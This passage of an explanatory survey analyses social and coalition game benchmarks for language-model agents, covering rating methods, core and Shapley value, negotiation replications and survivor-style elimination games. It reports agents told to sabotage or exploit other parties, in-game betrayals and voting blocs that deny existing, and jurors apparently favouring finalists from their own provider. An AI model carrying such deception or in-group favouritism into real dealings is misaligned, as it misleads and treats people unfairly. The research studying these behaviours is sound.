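At a table with six opponents of skill 1, GPT-5.5 has a 5.64/11.64 chance of winning, or about 48 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if all seven players were equal. If GPT-5.2 replaces one of the six, the total skill rises to 13.74, and the chances become 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 23 per cent for GPT-5.2. The ratio between the two chances is the same as before. In the real games, GPT-5.5, by far the strongest player, won 68 of 152, or 45 per cent.

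Murphy estimates the skills with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing any results. The prior for every model's skill is a gamma distribution with an average of 1, which keeps the estimates sensible when there are few games. For example, one model played a single game and lost it. Without a prior, its estimated skill would have been zero, but Murphy's method gives 0.89, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 3.35.

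No simple formula gives the answer for all 49 models at once, so Murphy uses a Gibbs sampler, which splits a hard calculation into easy steps. To see how it works, imagine that each player has an alarm clock that can ring at any moment, and that the first to ring wins the game. If a clock's chance of ringing in the next instant is proportional to its owner's skill, each player's chance of winning is its share of the total skill, exactly as in the formula. The sampler then alternates between two steps:

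1. Using the current skills, draw a random time for the first ring in each game. On average this is 1 divided by the total skill at the table, so it comes sooner at stronger tables.
2. Using those times, draw a new skill for each model from a gamma distribution whose average is (1 + its wins) / (1 + the total time of its games).

The second step accounts for the strength of the opposition. Suppose a model wins 10 games out of 50. If the total skill at its tables is 7, its games last a total of about 7.1 units of time, and its skill averages 11/8.1, or about 1.35. If the total skill is 14, the games last about 3.6 units, and the same 10 wins give it a skill of about 2.4. Murphy repeats the two steps 2,000 times, discards the first 500 rounds because they depend on the starting values, and reports the average of the rest.

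The spread of those draws shows how certain the order is, not how large the lead is. The probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2 is 99.8 per cent. The probability that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than the third model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is only about 66 per cent, so their order could easily change with more games.

### Testing the assumptions

All these ratings assume that an agent has one fixed skill level. However, the role ratings in SocialGym show that an agent's skill can differ between roles in the same game, and models also differ in which games they play well. An overall rating is therefore an average over a particular mix of games and roles, and a different mix could change the ranking.

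The rating models also assume that a player's rating doesn't depend on which opponents it faces. He and colleagues tested this by rating each language model separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models on the leaderboard. The ratings changed by only 8 points on average. Win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents were also within two percentage points of Elo's predictions in 21 of 25 cases. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o won 38 per cent against stronger opponents, compared with a predicted 42 per cent.

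This is good evidence that a strong model's rating doesn't come from beating weak ones. It is weaker evidence about relations between particular agents, whose effects can cancel out within a group. Murphy found one such relation in Agent Island, where eliminated players tend to favour a finalist from their own provider, and acknowledges that the scoring model leaves it out.

Alliances are a more basic difficulty. Plackett–Luce assumes that a third player can't change the odds between two others, but players form alliances to change those odds. In three-player HUPI, for example, two allies can shut out the third player. If A and B are equally good and C prefers to ally with A, A will beat B whenever C is present. A's rating counts these wins as skill. That may be fair if A earned the alliance by being persuasive or reliable, but not if C just prefers agents that write like C.

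A single rating per agent cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each agent in such a cycle wins 70 per cent of its matches against the next, the best Bradley–Terry fit rates all three equally and predicts 50 per cent for every match. Pooling results from several games can also create a cycle, even if no single game contains one. Suppose three agents rank A, B, C in one game, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. Then A outscores B in two of the three games, B outscores C in two, and C outscores A in two. COMPACT's test for several separate skills could detect a pooled cycle like this, but not a cycle within a single game, because it gives each agent one number per game.

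Cycles also make ratings sensitive to which agents enter. Suppose the agents are Rock, Paper and Scissors, and a second copy of Rock is added. Paper now beats two of its three opponents and Scissors only one, so Paper ranks first although no agent has changed. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Elo's vulnerability to redundant entrants. This matters for suites that test several versions of one company's model, since these may play alike.

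One alternative, mentioned in *Deviation Ratings* (2025), is a multidimensional form of Elo that gives each player several numbers so that it can represent cycles. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes voting methods, which treat each game as a voter that ranks the agents, and Nash averaging, which derives ratings from the equilibrium of a game whose moves are the agents. Adding a copy of an agent doesn't affect Nash averaging. But *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation* finds that earlier game-theoretic methods guarantee full protection against copies only in two-player zero-sum games, and most of the games in these suites are not of that type.

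There is also a good argument for keeping the simple model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) examined real games that did not fit the Bradley–Terry model and found that Elo still often predicted results better than more complex methods. The complex methods were more accurate only when each player had many games to learn from. COMPACT has 928 matches spread over 20 game types, so a more complex model might well fit noise in the data.

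### Ratings and progress over time

Even a perfect rating of this kind would be relative. If every agent's strength doubled, the ratios between them would stay the same, and so would every predicted result. He and colleagues fix the average rating at 1000, so an improvement shared by all ten models would not raise it. In Agent Island only the prior sets the scale, so GPT-5.5's rating of 5.64 shows only how it compares with the other models in the pool.

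Comparing players within a group also fails to reveal changes in how well the whole group does. In Li and Shirado's experiment, all-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. Comparisons within each group would miss this difference, because identical players should outscore each other equally often.

Researchers need a fixed reference to measure progress. Plomecka and colleagues keep a set of unchanged models and fix their average rating, so that new entrants don't shift the scale. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had their models play several levels of Stockfish, a chess program with known ratings, but they warn that the converted ratings are less reliable outside the range of those levels.

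Social games have no standard reference player like the chess engine Stockfish, so He and colleagues used a player that chooses legal moves at random and fixed its rating at 1000. Over all 18 competitive games, the median model was rated 125 points higher, which means it would outscore the random player only about twice as often as the random player would outscore it. The lead was 205 points in hidden-role games but only 10 in the matrix games, where two models did clearly worse than random. The small lead in the matrix games is partly unavoidable, because random play is an equilibrium in two of the four, including rock-paper-scissors.

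A random player never improves, so a later generation of models with a larger lead over it would probably have made real progress. But in free-for-all games, the random player takes only one seat, and its score still depends on how the models in the other seats treat it. He and colleagues therefore do not regard the anchored ratings as an absolute measure of social intelligence, and they have not yet compared the models with human players.

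## What do coalition games test?

In a coalition game, players earn a payoff by forming a group, and they have to agree on who joins and how to divide the payoff. Game theorists describe such a game by listing how much each possible group could secure on its own. They write *v*(AB) for the amount that A and B could secure together.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, can earn 180 together, any two can earn 100, and one alone earns nothing. If they divide the 180 as 90 for A, 60 for B and 30 for C, then B and C have only 90 between them and could earn 100 by leaving A out. An equal division gives any two players 120, so no pair would gain by leaving the third out.

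### The core and the Shapley value

The **core** is the set of divisions that no group has a reason to leave. A division is in the core if it hands out exactly what all the players can earn together and gives every group at least as much as that group could secure on its own. In the example, any two players must get at least 100 of the 180, so the core contains every division in which nobody gets more than 80.

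The **Shapley value**, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, picks out one division according to what each player contributes. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, and that each is paid the amount by which its arrival raises what the group can earn:

pay of player *i* = *v*(players already there, plus *i*) − *v*(players already there)

A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the coalition's value across all possible orders of arrival. In the example, the first player to arrive adds nothing, the second adds 100 and the third adds 80. Each player comes first, second and third equally often, so each gets 60.

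The core and the Shapley value can give different divisions when players have different resources. Suppose A owns a machine that earns 100 with one operator, and B and C can both operate it. If A promises B 10, A and C could drop B and share that 10 between them. The same is true of any amount promised to either operator, so the only division in the core gives A everything. The Shapley value gives A about 67 and each operator about 17, because A completes a working pair in four of the six orders in which the players can join, and each operator does so in one.

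If A settles for 67, it has bargained badly by the first standard and fairly by the second. A researcher grading the players in such a game has to choose between the two standards.

### The three-player majority game

In this three-player game, any two players can take a prize of 100. Adding the third player does not increase the prize, and a player alone gets nothing.

The core is empty, meaning that no division is stable. A stable division would have to give each pair of players, A and B, A and C, and B and C, at least 100 between them. Adding these three conditions counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 150, but it is only 100.

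Every agreement can therefore be undercut. In the table below, each new agreement gives both its members more than they had under the previous one.

| Agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A and B | 55 | 45 | 0 |

Sharing the prize equally among all three players isn't stable, since any two of them could take 50 each instead of 33. The Shapley value still gives each player a third of the prize, but any player can make another a better offer.

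An agent playing this game has to choose a partner, decide how much to ask for, and judge whether the partner will keep its word. These choices affect one another. If A asks B for 60, B is left with 40 and can probably get 50 from C, so a tough bargainer may end up with nothing. If all three players are equally good and the winning pair always splits evenly, each player is in the pair two thirds of the time and earns 33 on average. An agent that asks for 45, and is always chosen because of it, averages 45. One that holds out for 60 has to be in the winning pair at least 56 per cent of the time to average more than 33.

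Players must judge whether promises will be kept, because the largest offer may come from the least reliable player. Suppose B offers A 50 and C offers A 60, and that A gets nothing if its partner backs out. C's offer is better on average only if C is more than five sixths as likely as B to keep its word. The player who has been left out has the strongest reason to promise a lot, since it has nothing to lose.

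Because the offers could go on forever, the rules about when talking stops strongly affect the result. An agent that makes its offer in the last permitted message leaves its rivals no chance to reply. Timing an offer this way is a real bargaining skill, but an agent may also win this way by accident.

The empty core also affects how to interpret a broken agreement. In the majority game, somebody always has a good reason to break the current agreement, so frequent betrayals don't show that the agents are bad at cooperating. In the earlier example, where all three players together earn 180, betrayal is usually a mistake, because two players who abandon an equal division get 100 between them instead of 120.

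### Coalition in the COMPACT arena

In COMPACT's Coalition game, every player holds the same amount of assets, visible to all the others. Some of the players form a coalition by contributing their assets, but only if they agree on how to divide the benefits. Shoresh and colleagues intend the game to test how agents form groups and allocate resources. They leave the exact payoffs to a supplement, and their main text doesn't establish whether the game has a core, meaning a division of the benefits that no group of players could improve on by forming its own coalition.

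When players have equal assets and a group's earnings depend only on its size, the core is empty exactly when some smaller group could earn more per head than all the players together. Suppose five players each hold 20. If a coalition earns in proportion to its assets, earnings per head are the same in a group of any size, and an equal division among all five is stable. If any three players can take the whole 100, they get about 33 each instead of 20, and the core is empty. An agent that insists on including everyone would do well in the first game and badly in the second.

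Coalition games can test how agents choose partners only if there are at least three players. With two, nobody can be left out or make a rival offer, so the game is only about how to divide the benefits.

All players in Coalition start with equal assets, so the game cannot test how an agent uses an advantage, such as owning the only machine, or resists another player's advantage. Many real negotiations involve such advantages.

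Shoresh and colleagues also record the share of the common resource each player demands each turn, as a measure of assertiveness. This is more informative than the final payoff alone, because a player may finish with nothing if it asked for too much, or if the other two preferred each other even though it asked for very little.

### Negotiation over several issues

Players in coalition games often have to settle several questions at once rather than just divide a sum of money, and each player cares about different questions. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of this kind from an exercise used to teach negotiation.

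Six parties negotiate over a construction project with five open issues, such as whether a tower should have three, four or five storeys. Each party has a private table of points for every option, adding up to 100 for its ideal deal, and a minimum total that it will accept. The first party opens with a proposal. The parties then make 24 more proposals in random order, explaining each one, and the first party makes the final one. A deal passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including two that hold a veto.

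In the main game, 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and only 12 would satisfy all six parties. The parties have to find one of these deals without revealing their scores. They can gain jointly because a party that gives way on an issue it hardly cares about may win support on one that matters to it.

The veto makes the positions very unequal. If a passing deal gave the parties a fixed sum to divide, the Shapley value would give each veto holder 30 per cent and each of the other four parties 10 per cent. But the main score is the percentage of games that end in a passing deal, regardless of how well any single party does. One model usually plays all six parties, so the score measures whether six copies of a model can reach an agreement, which is a different skill from getting good terms for oneself.

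In tests by Abdelnabi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81 per cent of games and a unanimous one in 33 per cent, compared with 20 and 8 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reached fewer agreements when the researchers told some parties to be greedy or to sabotage the deal.

### What the replication found

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with 14 models, running each condition 20 times. It tested the claims that the benchmark compares models objectively, that its games are diverse and easy to adjust, and that agents told to be greedy or hostile harm the group.

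They reject the first claim, mainly because the ranking of the models changes from game to game. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 80 per cent of the main games. In another game it never reached one, while Qwen2.5-72B did in 80 per cent of runs. In a third game Mistral-Small did better than Qwen, by 40 per cent to 30. Chance could easily explain that last difference, which is only two games out of 20, but not Mistral-Small's fall from 80 per cent to zero.

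Small samples are a problem throughout. A success rate of 55 per cent over 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about a third and three quarters. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini in the main game, 75 per cent to 55, is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o negotiates better.

The prompt also affected the results. It can include up to four aids, covering earlier deals, the other parties' preferences, candidate deals and planning. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, and Qwen's from 80 to 95 per cent. Both models reached their highest rate with none of the aids. A researcher's choice of prompt could put the gap between the two models at 25 points or at 85.

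Some of the original scores came from faults in the code. When a model left out the marker around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to the other parties, and the evaluation counted this as the model leaking its secrets. If the first party's final proposal was unreadable, the program used that party's last readable proposal instead. The evaluation also lowered the first party's minimum by ten points, so more deals passed. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected these faults, which they say do not invalidate the original results.

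A simple program that doesn't talk raises a more serious doubt about what the benchmark tests. Each party in turn takes the latest proposal and goes through the issues in random order, switching to options it prefers until it reaches its own minimum. In the main game, this procedure found a passing deal in 63 per cent of runs and a unanimous one in 47 per cent. GPT-4 reached passing deals more often, but unanimous ones less often. In the other three games the program produced unanimous deals in 58 to 82 per cent of runs, against 10 to 81 per cent for GPT-4. (Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote this program because they could not reproduce the original baseline, which found passing deals in only 37 per cent of main games.)

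Garcia and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*. They found that a single agent did about as well as several negotiating agents in many of the scenarios. A high score in those scenarios is therefore poor evidence that a model is skilled at persuading or judging other agents. It may only show that the model is good at searching for a deal that meets several constraints.

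The games were also less varied than Abdelnabi and colleagues had suggested. All the original games were about construction projects, and so were ten new ones that GPT-4 wrote from the original instructions. After Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the instructions, GPT-4 also produced negotiations about a military budget and a conference. The difficulty was easier to vary than the topic. As in the original study, agents reached more deals when there were fewer parties or lower minimums.

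### Greedy parties and saboteurs

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues consider the third claim confirmed, but their results support only part of it. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study.

| Instructions to the parties | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| First party is greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
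| One neutral party is greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| All are greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| One party tries to prevent a deal | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| One party works against a chosen victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy first party reduced the number of deals, which makes sense because it holds a veto and makes the final proposal. But neither of the newer models reached fewer deals when there was a saboteur, and GPT-4o mini reached more. Both newer models reached more deals when one of the neutral parties was greedy.

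The voting rule may explain why the saboteur did so little damage. A deal needs the support of only five of the six parties, so the others can leave out one party that has no veto. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy party may lead the rest to concede earlier or form a broader coalition. With 20 runs per condition, some of the increases may also be due to chance.

The effects on individual parties reproduced better. A greedy party scored more points than when it cooperated, and a party chosen as a victim scored fewer. The percentage of deals cannot show either effect, because a deal that exploits one party still counts as a success. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues therefore also tracked the worst-off party's score and the product of all the parties' scores, which falls when points are spread unevenly. In ordinary play, these measures mostly rose and fell with the total, so the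 agents were not reaching deals by sacrificing one party.

### Do agents form stable groups?

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies a simpler decision, in which agents choose a group and its members split the earnings equally instead of bargaining over them. This is a *hedonic game*, meaning that each player cares only about who else is in its own group.

The main test is **Nash stability**. A set of groups is Nash-stable if no single agent would prefer to work alone or move to another group, assuming no group could refuse the agent. The core instead requires that no set of agents would all prefer to leave and form a new group together, so a set of groups can pass either test and fail the other.

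When group members share their joint value equally, there may be no stable way to group them. Guo and colleagues give an example with a strong agent worth 0.85 alone and a weak one worth 0.25 alone. Together they are worth 0.63, or about 0.32 each, because the weak agent adds no new skill and coordinating lowers their joint value. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, the strong agent then gains by leaving, and the weak agent follows it again.

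In the experiment, six agents sorted themselves into groups to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and two on Meta's Llama-3-70B, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to stay in their group or move to another, and one of them could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

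Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions. When they asked the agents directly for their preference, 41.8 per cent of episodes ended in a stable arrangement. This rose to 58.4 per cent when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2 per cent when a prompt guided them through the members' skills, how well these fitted together, each group's likely performance and the effort needed to coordinate. Random groups were stable in 28.3 per cent of episodes.

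"Stable" here means that no agent *said* it wanted to move. Guo and colleagues asked each agent three times about every alternative group and took the majority answer. They did not require the answers to agree with the formula that they use for a group's value:

value of a group = average of its best scores in the three skills − 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3

By this formula, even the weakest of the six agents is worth 0.51 on its own, while no agent gets more than 0.20 as its share of any group of two or more. The only Nash-stable arrangement is therefore six groups of one. Yet with the best prompt the agents formed 2.8 groups on average, so all six can have worked alone in at most 36 per cent of episodes. Many of the arrangements that counted as stable must have contained agents that would have gained by leaving their groups, according to the study's own measure of value.

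The agents may still have had good reasons to stay together. The prompt asked them to estimate the cost of coordination, and their estimates may have been lower than the formula's. They may also have benefited from different skills, since mixed groups of models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 68 to 76 per cent when all the agents ran on the same model. But the 73.2 per cent figure shows only how often the agents were content with their groups, not whether they chose well.

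### Which results are theorems?

Guo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, stable groups exist and agents moving one at a time will reach them. One condition is that whenever an agent gains by moving, the total value of all the groups also rises. Another is that each agent judges the value of groups accurately enough to tell good ones from bad ones. Its error must be less than δ/2, where δ is the smallest difference between the values of two groups to that agent.

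The models in the experiment do not meet the second condition. Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so the margin of error would have to be below 0.04 to meet it, but they estimate a margin of 0.14 to 0.22. Their estimate of δ also looks far too high, because by their formula one of the GPT-4 agents gets a share of 0.185 if it pairs with a particular Claude agent and 0.182 with a particular Llama agent, a difference of only 0.003.

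Another theorem replaces accuracy with consistency, the probability that an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It gives a minimum probability that the groups will be stable, assuming that the agents' decisions are independent of each other. With a consistency of 0.86 on about five close decisions and 0.98 on ten easy ones, the result is:

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

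The observed 73.2 per cent is well above this minimum, but this is a weak test of the theory because any result over 35 per cent would have passed. The last factor, 0.90, is also an estimate from the experiment, the share of episodes with consistent answers that ended in a stable arrangement. The theorem guarantees only 0.38 for that factor, and using that value would lower the minimum to about 15 per cent.

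Across the conditions, agents that answered more consistently formed stable groups more often. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of stability, since an agent that keeps changing its answer is more likely to say at some point that it wants to move. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten.

### Finding coalitions in conversation

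When agents make their deals in ordinary conversation, researchers have to infer from the messages who allied with whom. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, tried to automate this for *Diplomacy*, using 140 online games between people. Because a player may have agreements with several others at once, some of which may conflict, the method looks for separate agreements between pairs of players, each about what particular units will do next.

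GPT-4o lists the places that two players mention in their messages. Models built for Cicero, Meta's *Diplomacy* agent, then predict each unit's move with and without the conversation. If the conversation changes the prediction, the players may have agreed on something, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples makes the final decision on whether they did.

On the hand-labelled test data, 63 per cent of the agreements this method reported were real, and it found 48 per cent of all the real ones. GPT-4o alone found 47 per cent of the real agreements, but only 26 per cent of those it reported were real. Agreements are hard to find partly because they are rare. Only 2.6 per cent of the cases the researchers checked in the five hand-labelled games contained one.

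The method found 11,008 agreements in the remaining games, and the players kept 8,344 (76 per cent) of them. This is a poor estimate of how often people keep their word in *Diplomacy*, because more than a third of the reported agreements may not have existed. The method probably also misses vague agreements more often than explicit ones, and players may keep vague ones at a different rate.

Kulkarni and colleagues then tried to predict which agreements the players would keep. They scored each agreement by multiplying its strategic value to each player by that player's estimate of how likely the other was to honour it, then combining the two results. They compared this score with the scores of other orders the same units could have received. The agreed orders scored highest in 74 per cent of the cases where the players kept the agreement and 26 per cent of those where they broke it. A measure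 based only on the strategic value of the position barely distinguished kept agreements from broken ones. Predicting whether an alliance would hold therefore required estimating what each player could expect from the other, as it does for an agent choosing between two offers in the majority game.

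## What do survivor-style elimination games test?

Two allies in the three-player majority game can split the prize, but an elimination game has only one winner. A player without allies is easy to vote out, yet the members of a successful alliance eventually have to beat each other.

The conflict is sharpest when three players remain and vote to remove one of them, because any two can eliminate the third. Suppose A has promised to take B to the final, but C now looks easier to beat. If B can't retaliate afterwards, A loses nothing by breaking the promise. Some versions change this by letting the eliminated players choose the winner, so B would then have a vote on whether A wins.

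One resentful juror can greatly reduce a finalist's chance of winning. If each of five jurors is equally likely to choose either finalist, each finalist wins half the time. If one juror is certain to vote against a finalist, that finalist needs three of the other four votes, and its chance falls to 31 per cent. With two such jurors, the chance is 12.5 per cent. If a player can guarantee itself a place in the final by betraying one person who will then certainly vote against it, the betrayal improves its chance of winning only if it would otherwise reach the final less than 62.5 per cent of the time.

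These figures are based on the assumption that jurors know who betrayed them and hold it against the traitor. If votes are secret, jurors may not know. Even if they do, they may judge the finalists by their closing speeches instead. How much a betrayal reduces a finalist's chance of winning therefore depends on which models are on the jury.

Well before the current suites, Thudium, Cimini and colleagues built GPT-4 agents for a series of games modelled on *Survivor*, and added modules that let the agents set goals and reason about one another.

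### A match of Agent Island

Each round of Agent Island begins with private talks. Every remaining player, in random order, picks another player to talk to, so a popular player may have several talks and an unpopular one only the talk it starts. The players then make speeches, again in random order, and vote in secret, giving a written reason. A random draw settles any tie. The players learn who was eliminated but not who voted for whom, and everyone, including the eliminated players, updates their notes on the game. The five rounds involve 25 private talks, 25 speeches and 25 votes before the jury decides.

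In Murphy's sample match, XTFR voted out its old ally ZJLW in round five and then lost the final to PXBB. The two finalists listed their earlier votes in their closing speeches:

| Round | XTFR voted against | PXBB voted against | Player eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WGWF | FDDZ | WGWF |
| 2 | QSZX | QSZX | HQKM |
| 3 | QSZX | QSZX | QSZX |
| 4 | FDDZ | FDDZ | FDDZ |
| 5 | ZJLW | ZJLW | ZJLW |

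After the first round, XTFR and PXBB voted the same way every time. Both denied being part of a voting bloc, although PXBB told the group in round three that they had agreed to treat it as a warning sign if a player focused on who was allied with whom instead of on behaviour. This rule helped two players who were voting together, because anyone who pointed out their alliance would break it. QSZX pointed it out in round three, and both gave this as their reason for voting it out. In round four, PXBB gave a similar reason for voting against FDDZ, which had treated near-identical speeches as evidence of a bloc.

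FDDZ lost partly because of a reasoning mistake. In round three it voted against ZJLW because it believed that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB had all voted against QSZX in round two. This was impossible, because six players voted in round two and HQKM, who was eliminated, could not vote against itself. If ZJLW had joined XTFR and PXBB, QSZX would have had at least three votes and HQKM at most two, so QSZX would have gone out instead. QSZX said it had received three votes, so the round was a 3–3 tie and HQKM went out on a random draw. ZJLW must therefore have voted against HQKM, as QSZX and FDDZ did.

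QSZX and FDDZ needed one more vote to survive round three as a pair, and ZJLW was the obvious player to ask. FDDZ talked to ZJLW privately that round but then voted against it. The speeches contained all the information FDDZ needed, since XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW had each stated their round-two vote. An agent can therefore do badly in this game by failing to work out what has happened, even if it is good at making friends.

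By the end, XTFR had voted against four of the five jurors and PXBB against three. PXBB had told QSZX and FDDZ that it had voted against them, and it reminded the jury of this. Murphy does not print the jurors' votes, so it is unclear whether PXBB won because it had voted against fewer jurors, because it had been open about its votes, or because the jurors preferred its speech.

### Results from 999 games

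The table shows selected results from Murphy's 999 games between 49 models. Skill is the Plackett–Luce estimate, and an average player would win 14 per cent of its games.

| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 (45%) |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 (31%) |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 (28%) |
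| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 254 | 68 (27%) |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 (22%) |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.77 | 1.11–2.76 | 193 | 35 (18%) |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 37 (13%) |
| 28 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.35–0.95 | 289 | 22 (8%) |
| 49 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.14 | 0.00–0.50 | 32 | 0 |

GPT-5.5's interval overlaps slightly with GPT-5.2's, but the interval for the difference between the two models, 0.85 to 4.61, excludes zero. Murphy published the ranking in May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

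To win, a model has to survive five votes and then persuade a jury, and a single skill rating does not show which it does better. One model might reach the final in 60 per cent of its games and win half of those finals, while another might reach it in 40 per cent and win three quarters of them. Both would win 30 per cent of their games and could have the same rating.

A similar benchmark, by a developer who publishes as lechmazur, does report these skills separately. *Elimination Game Benchmark* charts how often each model goes out first and how often it wins once it reaches the final. In each round, the eight players who start the game, or those who remain, make one public statement of up to 80 words, rank each other as partners for private talks, and then hold three private exchanges with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words. They eliminate each other by secret vote until two remain, and a jury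 of the other six picks the winner.

The rules for ties differ from Agent Island's. The tied players make short statements and everyone votes again. If the vote is still tied, the player who has received the most votes over the whole game is eliminated, and if those totals are also tied, the program chooses at random. Surviving a close vote therefore leaves a player in a weaker position later. The ratings also use the full finishing order, so each game provides information about all eight players instead of only the winner.

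lechmazur's leaderboard of 24 models dates from early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview came first with 6.68 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, second with 6.66. Each rating has an uncertainty of about 0.3, so this was effectively a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash was last with 3.22.

The published extracts contain many examples of confusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended one alliance because its partner kept mentioning players who had already been eliminated. In other games, agents complained that an ally had repeated their private messages to somebody else. Some models probably lost because they could not keep track of the game or of who could read which messages, a failure more of general capability than of persuasion.

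lechmazur also counts how often a model betrays a player it has talked to in private. This is a poor measure of broken promises, because a private talk need not end in an agreement. An agent that talks to everyone will sooner or later have to vote against somebody it has talked to.

### Do jurors favour models from their own company?

Murphy used the Agent Island logs to test whether jurors favour finalists from their own provider, the company that made the model. The analysis includes only games whose finalists came from different providers. It has 3,601 observations, each recording whether a particular juror voted for a particular finalist.

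A linear regression then compares the votes of jurors who share a finalist's provider with those of jurors who do not, controlling for the general popularity of each provider's finalists. This control matters because OpenAI's finalists win an estimated 61 per cent of the votes of other companies' models. In a simple count, some of this popularity would look like loyalty. Murphy also adjusts for the fact that votes within a game are not independent, since the jurors hear the same speeches.

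On average, sharing a provider made a juror 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist. The effect varied between providers:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from the same provider's models (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

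Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. The intervals for Google and xAI are too wide to support Murphy's description of the effect as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's interval includes both no preference and a preference as large as the average. The evidence that OpenAI's models differ from Anthropic's is stronger. Their estimates are 12 points apart, about three times the standard error of the gap if the two estimates are independent.

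Jurors may favour models from their own company without recognising them. The game hides the models' identities, so a juror could only recognise one from how it writes or plays. Models trained by the same company may write alike and share ideas about what makes a good player, and a juror may prefer a familiar style. If OpenAI's models tend to argue that the winner should be whoever followed a consistent rule, jurors from OpenAI may find that argument more convincing.

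Agents in these games pay attention to style. QSZX treated similar wording as evidence of a secret alliance, and in the Elimination Game, Claude 3.5 Haiku remarked that two rivals' statements were "suspiciously similar". In both cases the agent became more suspicious because two other players sounded alike, which doesn't show how it would react to a player who sounds like itself.

The preference might also arise earlier in the game. If models from the same company form alliances more easily, a juror may be rewarding an old ally in the final vote, with little regard for the closing speeches.

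Part of the effect could come from differences in skill. The regression gives each company one level of popularity, but OpenAI's models range in skill from 0.15 for o4-mini to 5.64 for GPT-5.5. Murphy also changed the pool of models over time. If OpenAI's strongest models happened to play when more of the other players were also from OpenAI, they would have won more votes from OpenAI jurors for that reason alone.

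Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by having another model rewrite both closing speeches in a neutral style before the jury reads them. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause. Using jurors who had not played in that game would remove the effect of old alliances.

The preference is too small to explain GPT-5.5's lead. A fifth juror decides the result only when the other four split 2–2, which happens three times in eight if each is equally likely to vote for either finalist. An extra 15.7 percentage points of support from one OpenAI juror therefore raises an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning by about 6 points. But that could easily change the order of two closely rated models.

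### Persuading a jury or timing an attack

Several other suites have games in which players remove each other, but they differ in what happens at the end.

| Game | What decides the winner | What matters most at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Island | Votes of five eliminated players | Persuasion |
| Elimination Game | Votes of six eliminated players | Persuasion |
| SocialGym's Survivor | Votes of a jury | Persuasion |
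| SocialGym's Dead Last | How the survivors split the prize | Predicting the other survivor |
| COMPACT's Survivor | Being the last player alive | Timing of attack |
| *Cooperate to Compete* | Being first to conquer two regions | Timing of attack |

SocialGym (He et al.) includes both a jury game and a game without one. In Dead Last, the game without a jury, players vote each other out as in Survivor, but the game ends with a decision about how to split the prize. Eliminated players have no say in that decision, so a player needs their goodwill only while they can still vote. Comparing a model's results in the two games might show whether it can win over players it helped eliminate. But the ratings for this pair of games are the least reliable in the suite, so small differences between models would mean little.

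Players in COMPACT's Survivor shoot at each other instead of voting. They still talk before every round, so an agent needs persuasion to find allies and direct their fire. But a dead player cannot punish whoever betrayed it.

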